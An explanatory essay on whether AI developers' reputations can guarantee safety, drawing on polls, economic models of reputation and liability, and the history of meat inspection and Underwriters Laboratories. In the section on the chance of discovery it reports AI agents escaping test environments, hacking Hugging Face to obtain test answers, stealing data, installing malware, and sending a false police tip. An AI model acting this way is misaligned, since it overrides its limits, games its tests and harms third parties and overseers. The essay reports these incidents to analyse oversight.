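# Where public trust in frontier AI should rest when a developer's reputation is not enough

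## What does the public rely on when it trusts an AI company?

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI systems and, by extension, the few companies that build them. These systems answer questions, write software and increasingly work as agents, which take a goal and carry out the steps themselves using a browser, a command line or other programs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead the field, followed by Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies. A developer trains a large neural network on vast amounts of text, code and images, then trains it further to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Staff test the result, often use it inside the company for weeks or months, and then decide whether to sell access to it. The developer publishes a document called a system card with most major releases, which describes the tests and their results.

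Outsiders see the product and the system card, but much of what bears on safety is hidden from them, including what the system can do. A developer may state that its model gives no real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. Users who ask for such help learn little about the model without its safeguards, because the version on sale refuses many of these requests. Claims about testing are no easier to judge. A reader of a system card cannot tell which tests the staff ran but did not report, or how hard they tried to draw out dangerous behaviour.

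Security claims mostly concern the model's weights, the file of numbers that a thief could copy and run elsewhere. Companies have a good reason for secrecy here, because publishing their defences in detail would help attackers. Outsiders also know little about what happens inside a company before release, when staff already use a system that nobody else has examined. Finally, the public depends on the developer to report its own accidents. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that people know about the break-ins that AI systems committed during tests in 2026 only because the companies chose to disclose them. This is truer of Anthropic's cases, which the company found months later in its own records, than of the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, which noticed suspicious activity itself. Freedman and Hadfield are promoting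 a bill that would license private verifiers, but the problem they describe exists whether or not the bill is a good solution.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude towards a person or institution, whereas trustworthiness depends on whether they are in fact honest, competent and reliable. The philosopher Onora O'Neill drew on this difference in *A Question of Trust* (2002), the published version of her BBC Reith Lectures. People can mistakenly trust someone who deceives them or refuse to trust someone who deserves it. Raising trust across the board makes the second mistake less common but the first more common. O'Neill wanted trust to be well placed, meaning that people trust those who are trustworthy and not others. This requires evidence that people can assess, and she doubted that disclosure alone would provide it, because large amounts of published information can mislead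 people as easily as inform them.

O'Neill also observed that people keep relying on institutions they claim to distrust, and much the same is true of AI. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 US adults, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only 21% said they could trust AI-generated information "most of the time" or "almost all of the time", yet 51% had used AI to research topics that interested them.

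Feeling more knowledgeable about AI does not seem to make people trust it more. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), which surveyed 3,152 adults in June, found that 68% now call themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% a year earlier, while trust in the technology remained low and largely unchanged. Self-reported knowledge is also a weak measure of what people know. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), which surveyed a non-random sample of 5,154 adults, concluded that using AI appears to raise confidence considerably faster than knowledge. If that is right, trust could grow as people use AI more without becoming any better justified.

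### Claims that buyers cannot check

People have trouble checking even a chatbot's everyday answers. *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), an AP-NORC poll of about a thousand adults, found that only one in five said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate. A patient user can at least look up such an answer, but safety claims belong to a class of claims that are harder to check, which the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni described in 1973.

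Economists distinguished qualities that a buyer can inspect before purchase, such as the colour of a coat, from those that the buyer discovers only through use, such as the taste of tinned fish. Darby and Karni added credence qualities, which a buyer cannot judge even after normal use without further, costly information. Their example was the removal of an appendix. The operation is worth having if the organ is diseased, but the patient feels the same afterwards either way. The surgeon who recommends the operation also earns the fee for it, and so can profit from a dishonest recommendation.

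A frontier AI system has qualities of each kind. A programmer soon learns whether the model writes good code, but learns almost nothing, even over years of use, about whether it would help a terrorist or whether a foreign intelligence service has copied its weights. The main reason is that such harms are rare. Suppose one system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster in any given year, and another has a 1 in 100 chance. The first has about a 99.5% chance of getting through five years without a disaster, and the second about 95%. Five years without a disaster are therefore little evidence of which system the public has, even though the second is ten times as dangerous. The developer is in the surgeon's position, since it both assesses the danger and sells the product.

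Credence qualities, as Darby and Karni define them, are expensive to check but seldom impossible to check. Someone with the right skills and access to the model, the test records and the staff could settle many of the claims that a customer cannot. At present, the people with that access mostly work for the developer. The NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, reported in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that companies' internal evaluations were then more mature than independent ones and benefited from better access to the relevant material. It added that companies often keep these evaluations private and may judge themselves more leniently than an outsider would. The agency thought self-assessment was unlikely to be enough and considered independence crucial for public trust in the results.

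### The kinds of outside check

Policymakers tend to call all outside checking "third-party assessment." The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses the phrase for several closely related practices in which outside parties assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI systems. The differences matter because each practice is used to answer a different question. The table also includes capture, the usual term for when a checker comes to serve the interests of those it checks.

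| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A test of what an AI system can do or tends to do | An examiner takes a learner driver out on the road |
| Audit | An examination of a company's systems, records and practices against stated claims or standards, using non-public information | An accountant compares a charity's books with its bank statements |
| Certification | A checker's formal statement that a product or company meets a standard | A testing laboratory allows a manufacturer to put its safety mark on a kettle |
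| Accreditation | Formal approval of a checker by a body that checks the checkers | A government agency authorises a garage to carry out annual roadworthiness tests |
| Incident investigation | An inquiry, after something has gone wrong, into what happened and why | A fire investigator traces a house fire to a faulty socket |
| Capture | The state in which a checker serves the interests of those it checks instead of the public | A building inspector who hopes for a job with a local builder passes that builder's bad wiring |

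A model can do well on every test while its developer guards the weights carelessly, so even a sound evaluation can reveal nothing about the company. Audits are meant to cover such practices. NTIA recommended that auditors check, among other things, whether the system's controls and performance match the company's claims, whether the company has reduced the risks enough, and whether someone with real authority who did not build or run the system has reviewed it. Confidence in the answers should depend on what the auditor was allowed to see, and one proposal would grade audits by that access.

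A certificate summarizes an examination so that a stranger can use the result at a glance, but it omits the detail. Accreditation helps a stranger who has never heard of the certifier, though it raises the question of who oversees the accrediting body.

Even an honest, independent assessor can mislead the public if its tests are poor. Evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure are still notoriously difficult to build, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology, and experts agree little on which risks matter most or how they might arise.

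Four main candidates could take over some of the trust that the public now places in developers. Auditors would examine a developer from the inside and report whether its claims are true. Open evaluations would publish their methods and evidence, so that anyone with the skill could repeat a test and nobody would have to rely on a single checker. Insurers would risk their own money on their judgement of the risk and charge careless developers more. Regulators would use the law to demand information and, if they had the power, to stop a release.

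### What people tell pollsters

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked how much respondents trusted those leaders, 3% answered "a lot", 21% "some", 29% "not so much" and 45% "none at all" (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, September edition, 2026). Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports a sample of 1,202 adults.

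The doubt seems to concern motives more than ability. CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults to answer yes or no to whether AI companies and developers are trying to encourage AI's use for each of four purposes. In the poll, 78% thought the companies wanted to give themselves more power and 71% thought they wanted to make scientific and medical advances, so many people evidently believe both.

Surveys by the public relations firm Edelman found less trust in AI than in the technology sector as a whole, which includes phone makers and software firms that people have used for decades. Edelman's *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025) put global trust in the sector "to do what is right" at 76%, though *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reported a three-point fall in Edelman's next annual survey. Trust in AI itself was 49% worldwide, with 72% in China and 32% in the United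 States, so American distrust is a poor guide to opinion elsewhere.

The clearest evidence on who should test AI systems comes from a nationally representative Gallup survey, which Vigers and Lall describe in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* and the advocacy group Public Citizen dates to September 2025. In it, 72% of respondents said independent experts should test and evaluate the safety of AI systems before release, 48% said the government should, and 37% said each company should. The shares add up to more than 100%, so some respondents wanted more than one tester. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, asked a broader question about who should determine how such systems develop. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations took the top three places, and AI companies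 came fourth.

When asked to choose between the government and an AI company, more Americans trust the government, but they are still a minority. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll of 1,690 adults in June, asked "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe" in a dispute between Washington and Anthropic. Thirty per cent chose the US government and 14% the company, while 56% said they did not know enough to have an opinion. Other polls show that people want more regulation but doubt the government's ability to provide it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65% thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. In Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability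 to regulate it properly. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) summarises a September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, in which 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans.

An Edelman poll from October 2025 is harder to reconcile with the preference for experts. Edelman (2025) surveyed more than 5,000 people in Brazil, China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The firm's head, Richard Edelman, reported in Fortune (2025) that people trusted "someone like me" to tell the truth about AI twice as much, on average, as a chief executive or a government leader. Such a person has no motive to lie about a model's safety, but also no access to the evidence. By O'Neill's standard, trust in such a person is well placed on what a chatbot is like to use but not on whether its developer can control it.

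Large majorities support independent checks in principle. In September, 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. Verasight found 89% in favour of third-party review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and the same share in favour of making companies publish their safety test results. Questions about safety usually draw high support when they mention no drawback. Quinnipiac's question mentioned slower development, which makes its result the more convincing of the two.

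However, these questions don't define "independent." A respondent could have pictured a government laboratory, a university team or a firm that the developer hires. According to Claims Journal, the day before Quinnipiac released its results, President Trump announced an agreement in which AI executives accepted third-party safety assessments in place of new federal rules. Those assessments are voluntary, whereas Quinnipiac had asked about a requirement.

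## When is a company's reputation no longer enough?

People hire plumbers and buy mattresses without an inspector's report because a business that treats its customers badly tends to lose them. Fear of losing their reputation keeps many companies honest even where the law would never catch them. AI companies have reputations to lose too, and if that fear were strong enough, the public could take their word on safety without paying for auditors and regulators.

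### How a good name works as a guarantee

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the fear of losing customers is strong enough to keep a firm honest. They imagined a market in which no court enforces contracts and managers don't value honesty for its own sake. Buyers cannot judge quality before they pay, but they discover it afterwards and share everything they learn with one another. A firm that passes off poor goods as good ones makes one round of extra profit and then loses the customers who paid for quality.

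Even this does not guarantee honesty. If competition pushes the price down to the cost of making good products, an honest firm earns no profit and so has nothing to lose by cheating. Klein and Leffler showed that a firm keeps its promise only if the price is high enough that its continuing profits are worth more in total than the one-off gain from cheating. In effect, customers pay extra for goods they can trust. Adam Smith noticed the same thing two centuries earlier, when he attributed goldsmiths' high wages to the precious metals people entrusted to them.

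Cheating pays better if buyers talk to each other less, if they forget, or if new customers arrive who know nothing of the firm's past. A simplified version of the condition allows for this by including the chance of discovery:

d × (π / r) ≥ G

Here π is the yearly profit the company earns from its good name, r is the company's yearly discount rate, d is the chance that someone discovers the cheating, and G is the gain from cheating. Dividing π by r gives the value today of a profit that continues forever. At a rate of 10%, for example, $2 billion a year is worth $20 billion.

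Suppose a developer's good reputation earns it $2 billion a year, and it could gain $5 billion by skipping safety work it has promised to do.

| Situation | d | r | Expected loss, d × (π / r) | Gain, G | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery is likely | 0.9 | 10% | $18 billion | $5 billion | Yes |
| Discovery is unlikely | 0.2 | 10% | $4 billion | $5 billion | No |
| Discovery is likely, but the company is in a race | 0.9 | 40% | $4.5 billion | $5 billion | No |

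At a rate of 10%, the promise holds as long as the chance of discovery is at least one in four. At 40%, the company's reputation is worth only $5 billion, so the company would only break even by staying honest, even if discovery were certain. A race can raise r because a company that may lose its place to a rival next year has less reason to care about its profits in ten years. It can also raise G, since a lead of a few months is worth more when rivals are close behind.

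Reputation is probably weaker than these figures suggest. The calculation treats the loss as immediate, but a company that escapes notice for two years keeps its profits in the meantime. At a 40% discount rate, a $5 billion loss that begins two years from now is worth about $2.6 billion today. The calculation also assumes that customers leave. In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers suffer from the poor quality themselves, so they have reason to shop elsewhere. If an AI model breaks into a stranger's computers, the developer's customers lose nothing and may well keep buying. Only the profit that depends on a reputation for safety should count toward π, and this may be a small part of what a developer earns, since many Americans use AI products while distrusting the people who sell them.

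### Harm beyond a company's means

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines how liability, the legal duty to pay for the harm one causes, affects people and companies that could cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident for which they would owe $100,000 exactly like one for which they would owe $30,000. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it would never pay more than $100 million. It might also spend too little on safety once the plant was running.

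In Shavell's model, x is the cost of taking care, p(x) is the chance of an accident given that much care, and L is the harm an accident would do. Society does best when x + p(x)L is as small as possible. A company that has assets y, smaller than L, and weighs only its expected gains and losses will instead minimise x + p(x)y. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $5 trillion of harm, and a $2 billion precaution would remove the risk. The expected harm is $5 billion, so the precaution is worth its price to society. But the company's own expected loss is only $0.5 billion, so if it cared only about money it would skip the precaution, and it could do so without deceiving anyone.

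Reputation does not close the gap, because a company's market value already includes the profits its good name will bring in. Losing that name is therefore part of losing the $500 billion, not a further penalty.

Shavell found that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it took too little care. A careful company then avoids liability altogether, which gives it a stronger reason to be careful. However, a court has to be able to establish how careful the company was, and AI developers hold most of that evidence themselves.

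The problem also depends on the size of the accident. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The largest developers could probably pay for an accident near that threshold, but they could not pay for a pandemic.

### The chance of discovery

Klein and Leffler wrote about qualities that buyers discover by using the product. Most safety claims concern credence qualities, which buyers cannot verify even after use, so customers will rarely discover that a claim is false, and the chance of discovery depends on other people. In 2026, developers themselves were the main source of information about serious incidents.

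In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment, exploited a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that unknown AI agents had attacked it. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that the agents were its own, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*.

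That announcement led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found three break-ins at other firms that nobody had noticed at the time. Freedman and Hadfield trace them to a contractor's mistake that left a test environment online. The models took data from one of the firms and installed malware at another. As Anthropic kept looking, the count rose to the four incidents covered in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which it published in September.

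More cases followed in the autumn. By early October OpenAI had notified over 100 institutions about its agents' activity, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that the company was reviewing 50 petabytes of records at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Anthropic then reported that in July its AI model, Claude, had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, a case Fortune covered in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip did little harm because the police had marked it as spam, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable." Although they had the tip all along, they apparently learned its source only when the company told them.

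Freedman and Hadfield conclude that no independent institution would have discovered the July incidents or confirmed what happened if the companies had kept quiet. Victims can sometimes report incidents themselves, as Hugging Face did. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has also reported unapproved edits and an attempted exploit by agents that it believes OpenAI operated. But victims see only what reaches their own systems, and they may not be able to trace it. Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it, but the public learned from OpenAI whose agents they were. Victims also could not have reported earlier events inside OpenAI, whose teams had seen agents take unexpected actions and break out of test environments as early as May, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*.

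With five known incidents, the total could as easily be five as fifty. An outsider can't calculate d from any of this without knowing how many incidents the companies found but did not disclose, and how many they never found.

Employees could raise the chance of discovery, because they see much that customers cannot. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly." Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, but did not call it fake. Coxon also said that researchers who see the dangers carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI systems behave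 as intended, replied publicly that Coxon was right, and that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, behave that way.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI, which became public in early October, bears more directly on what outsiders can rely on, because he had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of the company's launches, the documents most outsiders have to go by. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" and that the failures this approach guarantees were growing along with the systems' abilities. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. In three and a half years, he wrote, he "never encountered a colleague who had experience making airplanes fly safely." OpenAI answered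 that it was tightening security in its research and testing and expanding its work with outside evaluators.

The published accounts of the two resignations are evidence of how careful two well-placed people thought their employers were, and Hubinger's reply makes it hard to dismiss Coxon as merely disgruntled. But the accounts do not describe a concealed incident or a false safety claim, so they do little to show that staff would expose a specific deception. An employee who tried would also risk dismissal. Bot Mutiny mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. In February, CNN (2026) relayed a report that the company had fired a safety executive who opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a colleague, which she denied, and that the dismissal was unrelated to any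 issue she had raised. Companies have legitimate secrets and legitimate reasons to fire people, but outsiders cannot tell legitimate dismissals from retaliation, and colleagues deciding whether to speak up may not be able to either.

### Promises under competition

AI developers have made many promises that they could break. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies on how they would test their models for severe risks and limit those risks. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compares such policies with what the companies do. Gallagher sets out the group's main complaints in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

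| Company | Commitment | The Midas Project's complaint | The company's reply or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Add safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model once it reaches "high" cybersecurity risk | OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex at that level in February 2026, apparently without them | The wording was ambiguous, and the safeguards were meant only for models that can also work alone for long periods |
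| Google | Run new risk evaluations when an update brings a material increase in performance | Google updated its Deep Think mode in February 2026, and the score on one reasoning test was more than double that of Gemini 3 Pro, but it published no new evaluations | The evaluations of the older model applied; Google later added that it had run further ones |
| xAI | Release no model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK | A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% | The limit did not apply to a model designed for coding |
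| Anthropic | Pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds | Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026 | It could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead" |

xAI's case looks most like a plain breach, because the limit was a number and the score was above it. The company's excuse is also weak. Coding models often work as agents, and Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater there than in a chatbot.

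The complaint against OpenAI depends on how one reads a passage in its safety framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the company was confident it had complied with the law. OpenAI said its tests and own experts had found no sign that the model could work independently for long periods. It also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on indirect tests. Several outside critics thought the passage was clear and that OpenAI had not followed it. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so the disagreement is also a legal one, but California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Customers had little chance of settling the matter themselves, and until it is settled, there is no established breach to hold against the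 company.

A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along. If so, the public used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to its evaluations of the previous model.

Anthropic, by contrast, announced the change itself. According to the law firm Cravath (2026), its revised policy no longer commits it to delaying potentially dangerous research on its own if it believes it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. Customers in Klein and Leffler's model punish a firm for cheating. Openly withdrawing a promise is not cheating, though it leaves the public with less to rely on. Anthropic also wrote a separate, less detailed document to comply with SB 53, so its more detailed commitments are not legally binding.

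The Midas Project campaigns on these questions, and three of the four companies dispute its reading. However, a second review supports its reading on the retreat from pausing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that prominent members of the panel share the institute's worries about advanced AI. Those shared worries are a reason to discount the letter grades, the best of which was Anthropic's C+, but they matter less for the finding about pledges, which anyone can check by comparing the old policies with the new.

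In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of very advanced AI. The team received about 1% to 2%, according to a New Yorker report cited by Tech Brew. Outsiders have almost no way to verify such a pledge because they cannot see how a company divides up its computing power.

The companies' own explanations fit the inequality well. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." If staff had found a dangerous ability, the policy could have forced a ruinous slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. In the formula's terms, the race had raised the gain from a convenient answer, and only people inside the company could tell whether an answer was honest.

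Several developers now say they would support a slowdown if everyone joined in. According to the Future of Life Institute, the proposals it reviewed in the first half of 2026 depended on companies in several countries stopping at the same time on verifiable terms, and no company committed to stopping first. This is a reasonable position for a company that fears being overtaken, but it also amounts to an admission that the benefit to its reputation would not make up for what it would lose by stopping alone.

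The law adds little to the penalty. According to Gallagher, the maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and OpenAI was valued at $730 billion at the time. A fine of that size would not change the answer in any row of the calculation for the hypothetical developer with $5 billion to gain.

### What reputation still achieves

In 2026, OpenAI made three decisions that each delayed its work or exposed it to criticism, and that a company indifferent to its reputation would have avoided. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI shelved the launch of its Astra model after the model failed the company's own safety tests. OpenAI also stopped training its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its own account in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).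 After the Hugging Face attack, it let outside researchers work on its premises for six days.

The inequality explains some of this candour. Hugging Face had already announced the attack when OpenAI admitted its part, and OpenAI could hardly assume that nobody would trace the agents. With d that high, admitting the truth was safer even for a purely selfish firm. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of good faith, because its break-ins had gone unnoticed for months when it went looking for them and published what it found. Its managers may have expected the story to come out anyway, or thought that candour would win customers. They may also have thought it right to tell people, a motive that Klein and Leffler exclude by assumption but that real managers sometimes have.

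Reputation is a good guarantee of much that AI companies sell. If a model writes bad code or a service keeps failing, customers will almost certainly notice within days, tell each other and switch to a competitor, so there is little need for an inspector. Reputation is a weaker guarantee of claims about what happens inside the company. It is weakest for rare disasters, where the problem may be discovered too late and the harm could exceed anything the company could pay.

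Freedman and Hadfield credit OpenAI and Anthropic for their disclosures, but argue that "a system that depends on voluntary transparency is not a safety system." Their objection holds even if every disclosure so far has been complete and sincere, because OpenAI decided when to stop and resume training, which researchers to admit, and for how long. Robinson, who had seen such decisions from inside the company, concluded that "stronger incentives for safety" would have to come largely from outside it. A developer short of money or about to lose its lead would have more to gain from silence when making the same choices, and outsiders could not tell that its disclosures had stopped.

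## How did other industries move trust from producers to outsiders?

Like people who use AI, people who buy meat, plug in a lamp or log in to a bank's website cannot check what matters most, and the seller knows more than they do. They once relied on the producer, or on a company the producer paid, until scandals, fires or break-ins made that hard to defend. Checking then moved to federal inspectors for meat, to a laboratory backed by fire insurers for lamps and, for websites, to public records that anyone can search.

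### Meat

For most of the nineteenth century, Americans bought meat from a local butcher and could complain to him in person. From the 1870s, the meatpackers Armour, Swift and Morris slaughtered animals in Chicago and sent the meat across the country in refrigerated railway cars. Customers in Boston never met the packers, so the packers advertised brands such as Armour Star and Swift Premium. They also gave tours, and by the turn of the century the stockyards drew 500,000 tourists a year, according to *Playing the Defense* (Newman, 2024).

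Foreign governments were the first to stop relying on American meatpackers' assurances. Between 1879 and 1881, Germany and other European countries banned American pork over fears of disease, and US meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882. Packers then urged the government to inspect exports, according to the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the US meat inspectorate, in its own history. Congress passed inspection laws in 1890 and 1891, and the second also offered voluntary inspection of meat for sale in other states.

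The 1891 inspection act gave meatpackers a government label that implied far more than inspectors had checked. In February 1906 Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filth and disease in the Chicago plants, and President Theodore Roosevelt sent two officials to investigate. *Conditions in Chicago Stock Yards* (Reynolds and Neill, 1906) reported that workers shovelled meat from dirty wooden floors, and that a freshly cleaned hog slid partway into a privy and was hung up unwashed with the others. Inspectors checked only whether the animal was healthy at slaughter, yet the label said the cans' contents had passed inspection under the 1891 act, followed by the words "Quality guaranteed." At two plants, workers were washing the labels off old cans, including one batch over two years old, heating the contents and preparing to attach new labels with the government's name on them.

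Newman objects that neither Reynolds nor Neill had experience in meatpacking, and that the Bureau of Animal Industry had accused Sinclair of deliberate misrepresentation. But the Bureau employed the inspectors, so it was defending its own work. Reynolds and Neill left out whatever they could not verify themselves, and they called the inspection of carcasses careful and conscientious, which makes the rest of their account easier to believe.

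The Meat Inspection Act became law on 30 June 1906. Federal inspectors then examined animals before and after slaughter, followed the meat through processing, approved the labels and enforced rules on cleanliness. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) counts 981 inspectors in 1906 and 2,290 a year later. A plant without inspection could not legally send meat to another state, so USDA could stop a plant by withdrawing its inspectors.

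Roosevelt wanted the packers to pay for inspection through a fee of at most 8 cents per animal. He preferred government funding, but he expected Congress to let the money run short once the public lost interest. The packers' representative told a House committee that they would accept any number of inspectors "provided we do not have to pay for them." Congress agreed to charge taxpayers instead. It protected the inspectors' funding with a permanent appropriation, but annual ones later replaced it, as J. J. Keller's *21 USC 694 Authorization of Appropriations* records. By 1990 some plants were slaughtering more than 400 cattle an hour, and the Institute of Medicine's *Cattle Inspection* (1990) found that the inspection workforce had not grown to match because it lacked resources, as Roosevelt had feared.

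The inspectors worked by sight, touch and smell. This is a reasonable way to find tuberculosis, which leaves visible lesions, but nobody can see or smell the bacteria that cause most food poisoning. In 1985, scientific advisers recommended a system in which each plant would work out where contamination could enter, control those points and keep records, and inspectors would check that the controls worked. In 1993, an outbreak of E. coli in the Pacific Northwest made 400 people ill and killed four, by FSIS's count. FSIS required the new system in 1996.

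In 2024, listeria in liverwurst from a Boar's Head plant in Virginia made 61 people ill, and ten of them died. Inspectors had seen problems at the plant, but no one acted on them in time. FSIS's *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025) found that state inspectors, working there under an agreement with the federal agency, had repeatedly recorded meat residue on equipment, cracked floors and condensation dripping onto exposed food. The plant had to fix each fault, but the faults kept recurring. FSIS stopped liverwurst production only after Maryland's health department found listeria in an unopened package from a shop, and it closed the whole plant four days later. FSIS has since told inspectors to look for patterns across violations. The review also mentions that federal money for such state inspections had not risen since 2020.

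### Who gained from the meat law?

Economic historians disagree about whose interests the inspectors served. Gabriel Kolko argued in 1963 that the big packers sought federal inspection to rescue their exports and burden their smaller rivals. *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection* (Libecap, 1991) instead traces the 1891 law to pressure from local slaughterhouses, which were losing business to cheap refrigerated beef, and from farmers, who feared the power of the few large companies that bought their cattle.

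Newman's account of the 1906 law falls between the two. He thinks reformers started it and the packers then reshaped it in their favour. They avoided the fee, and the new cleanliness rules cost them less than they cost competitors with older plants. He reports that the number of packers selling across state lines fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910. Newman is a fellow of the Mises Institute, which opposes most regulation, and he relies heavily on the trade press. The drop is also hard to reconcile with USDA's figure of more than 700 inspected establishments in 1907, unless most of it came later or many firms owned several plants. But the packers' own testimony supports his main point about who paid.

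The danger to health was real, however. Olmstead and Rhode (2004), in *The “Tuberculous Cattle Trust”*, dispute Libecap's claim that no documented threat to Americans' health prompted the 1891 law. They cite years of warnings from veterinarians before the law passed and the findings of later inspections. From 1906 to 1916, federal inspectors held back 1.26 million cattle for tuberculosis, 1.8% of those slaughtered, and condemned 288,000 of them outright.

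Those condemnations are also evidence that the packers had not captured the inspectors. The packers lost money on every condemned animal and had complained about such losses since the 1890s. Inspectors who served the packers would have let more meat through. The packers seem to have had more influence over Congress than over the inspectors, since they shaped who paid for inspection and which rivals suffered but did not get lenient checks on their own meat. An AI developer that backs an inspection law may likewise hope to shift costs onto taxpayers or competitors. That is a reason to read the law's funding and exemptions closely, but the developer's support does not show that the inspections would be weak.

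### Electrical goods

Electric light spread through shops, theatres and homes in the 1880s and 1890s, when few people knew how to install it safely. Buyers had to rely mostly on the manufacturer's assurance, since they could not see whether the wiring inside a wall was bad. Fire insurers had a stronger motive to question that assurance, because they paid for fire damage.

William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer who had worked as an inspector for Boston's fire insurers, checked the electrical installations at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago. Many were untried, but the fair ran without a major electrical fire, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. Merrill then founded what became Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in Chicago, with money from two associations of insurers, also known as underwriters. He had $350 worth of equipment and signed his first test report in March 1894.

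Rising fire losses created the demand for testing, but a disaster helped make the laboratory's findings useful to shoppers. In December 1903, about 600 people died in a fire at Chicago's Iroquois Theatre, where the fire-fighting equipment included tubes of powder that did nothing to stop the flames. UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago's Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire* suggests that Merrill was struck by how easily companies could sell worthless fire protection. He decided buyers needed a mark to show which devices worked.

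The insurers funded the laboratory at first, but the fees manufacturers paid for tests and labels came to support it. This client-pays arrangement, in which the company being checked chooses and pays its checker, gives the checker a reason to be lenient. In its early years, UL also had a strong reason to be strict, because its insurance backers would have had to pay for fires that a careless test let through. That connection has since weakened. UL Solutions, which now does the commercial testing, has been publicly traded since 2024 and competes for manufacturers' business with other laboratories approved by OSHA, the US workplace safety agency.

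To earn the label, a manufacturer submitted a product and UL's engineers tested it, increasingly against a published standard. UL published its first standard, for tin-covered fire doors, in 1903, and has written more than 1,700 since, according to UL Research Institutes' *129 Years*. Because the standards are published, manufacturers know in advance what their products must withstand, and city inspectors and competitors can see what the label means.

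A good sample, however, is weak evidence that later units will be as good. UL therefore began regularly visiting manufacturers' plants when it introduced its label for fire extinguishers. The reference entry *Underwriters Laboratories Inc* dates this to 1905, while UL dates it to 1906. UL later extended the visits to all the consumer products it approved.

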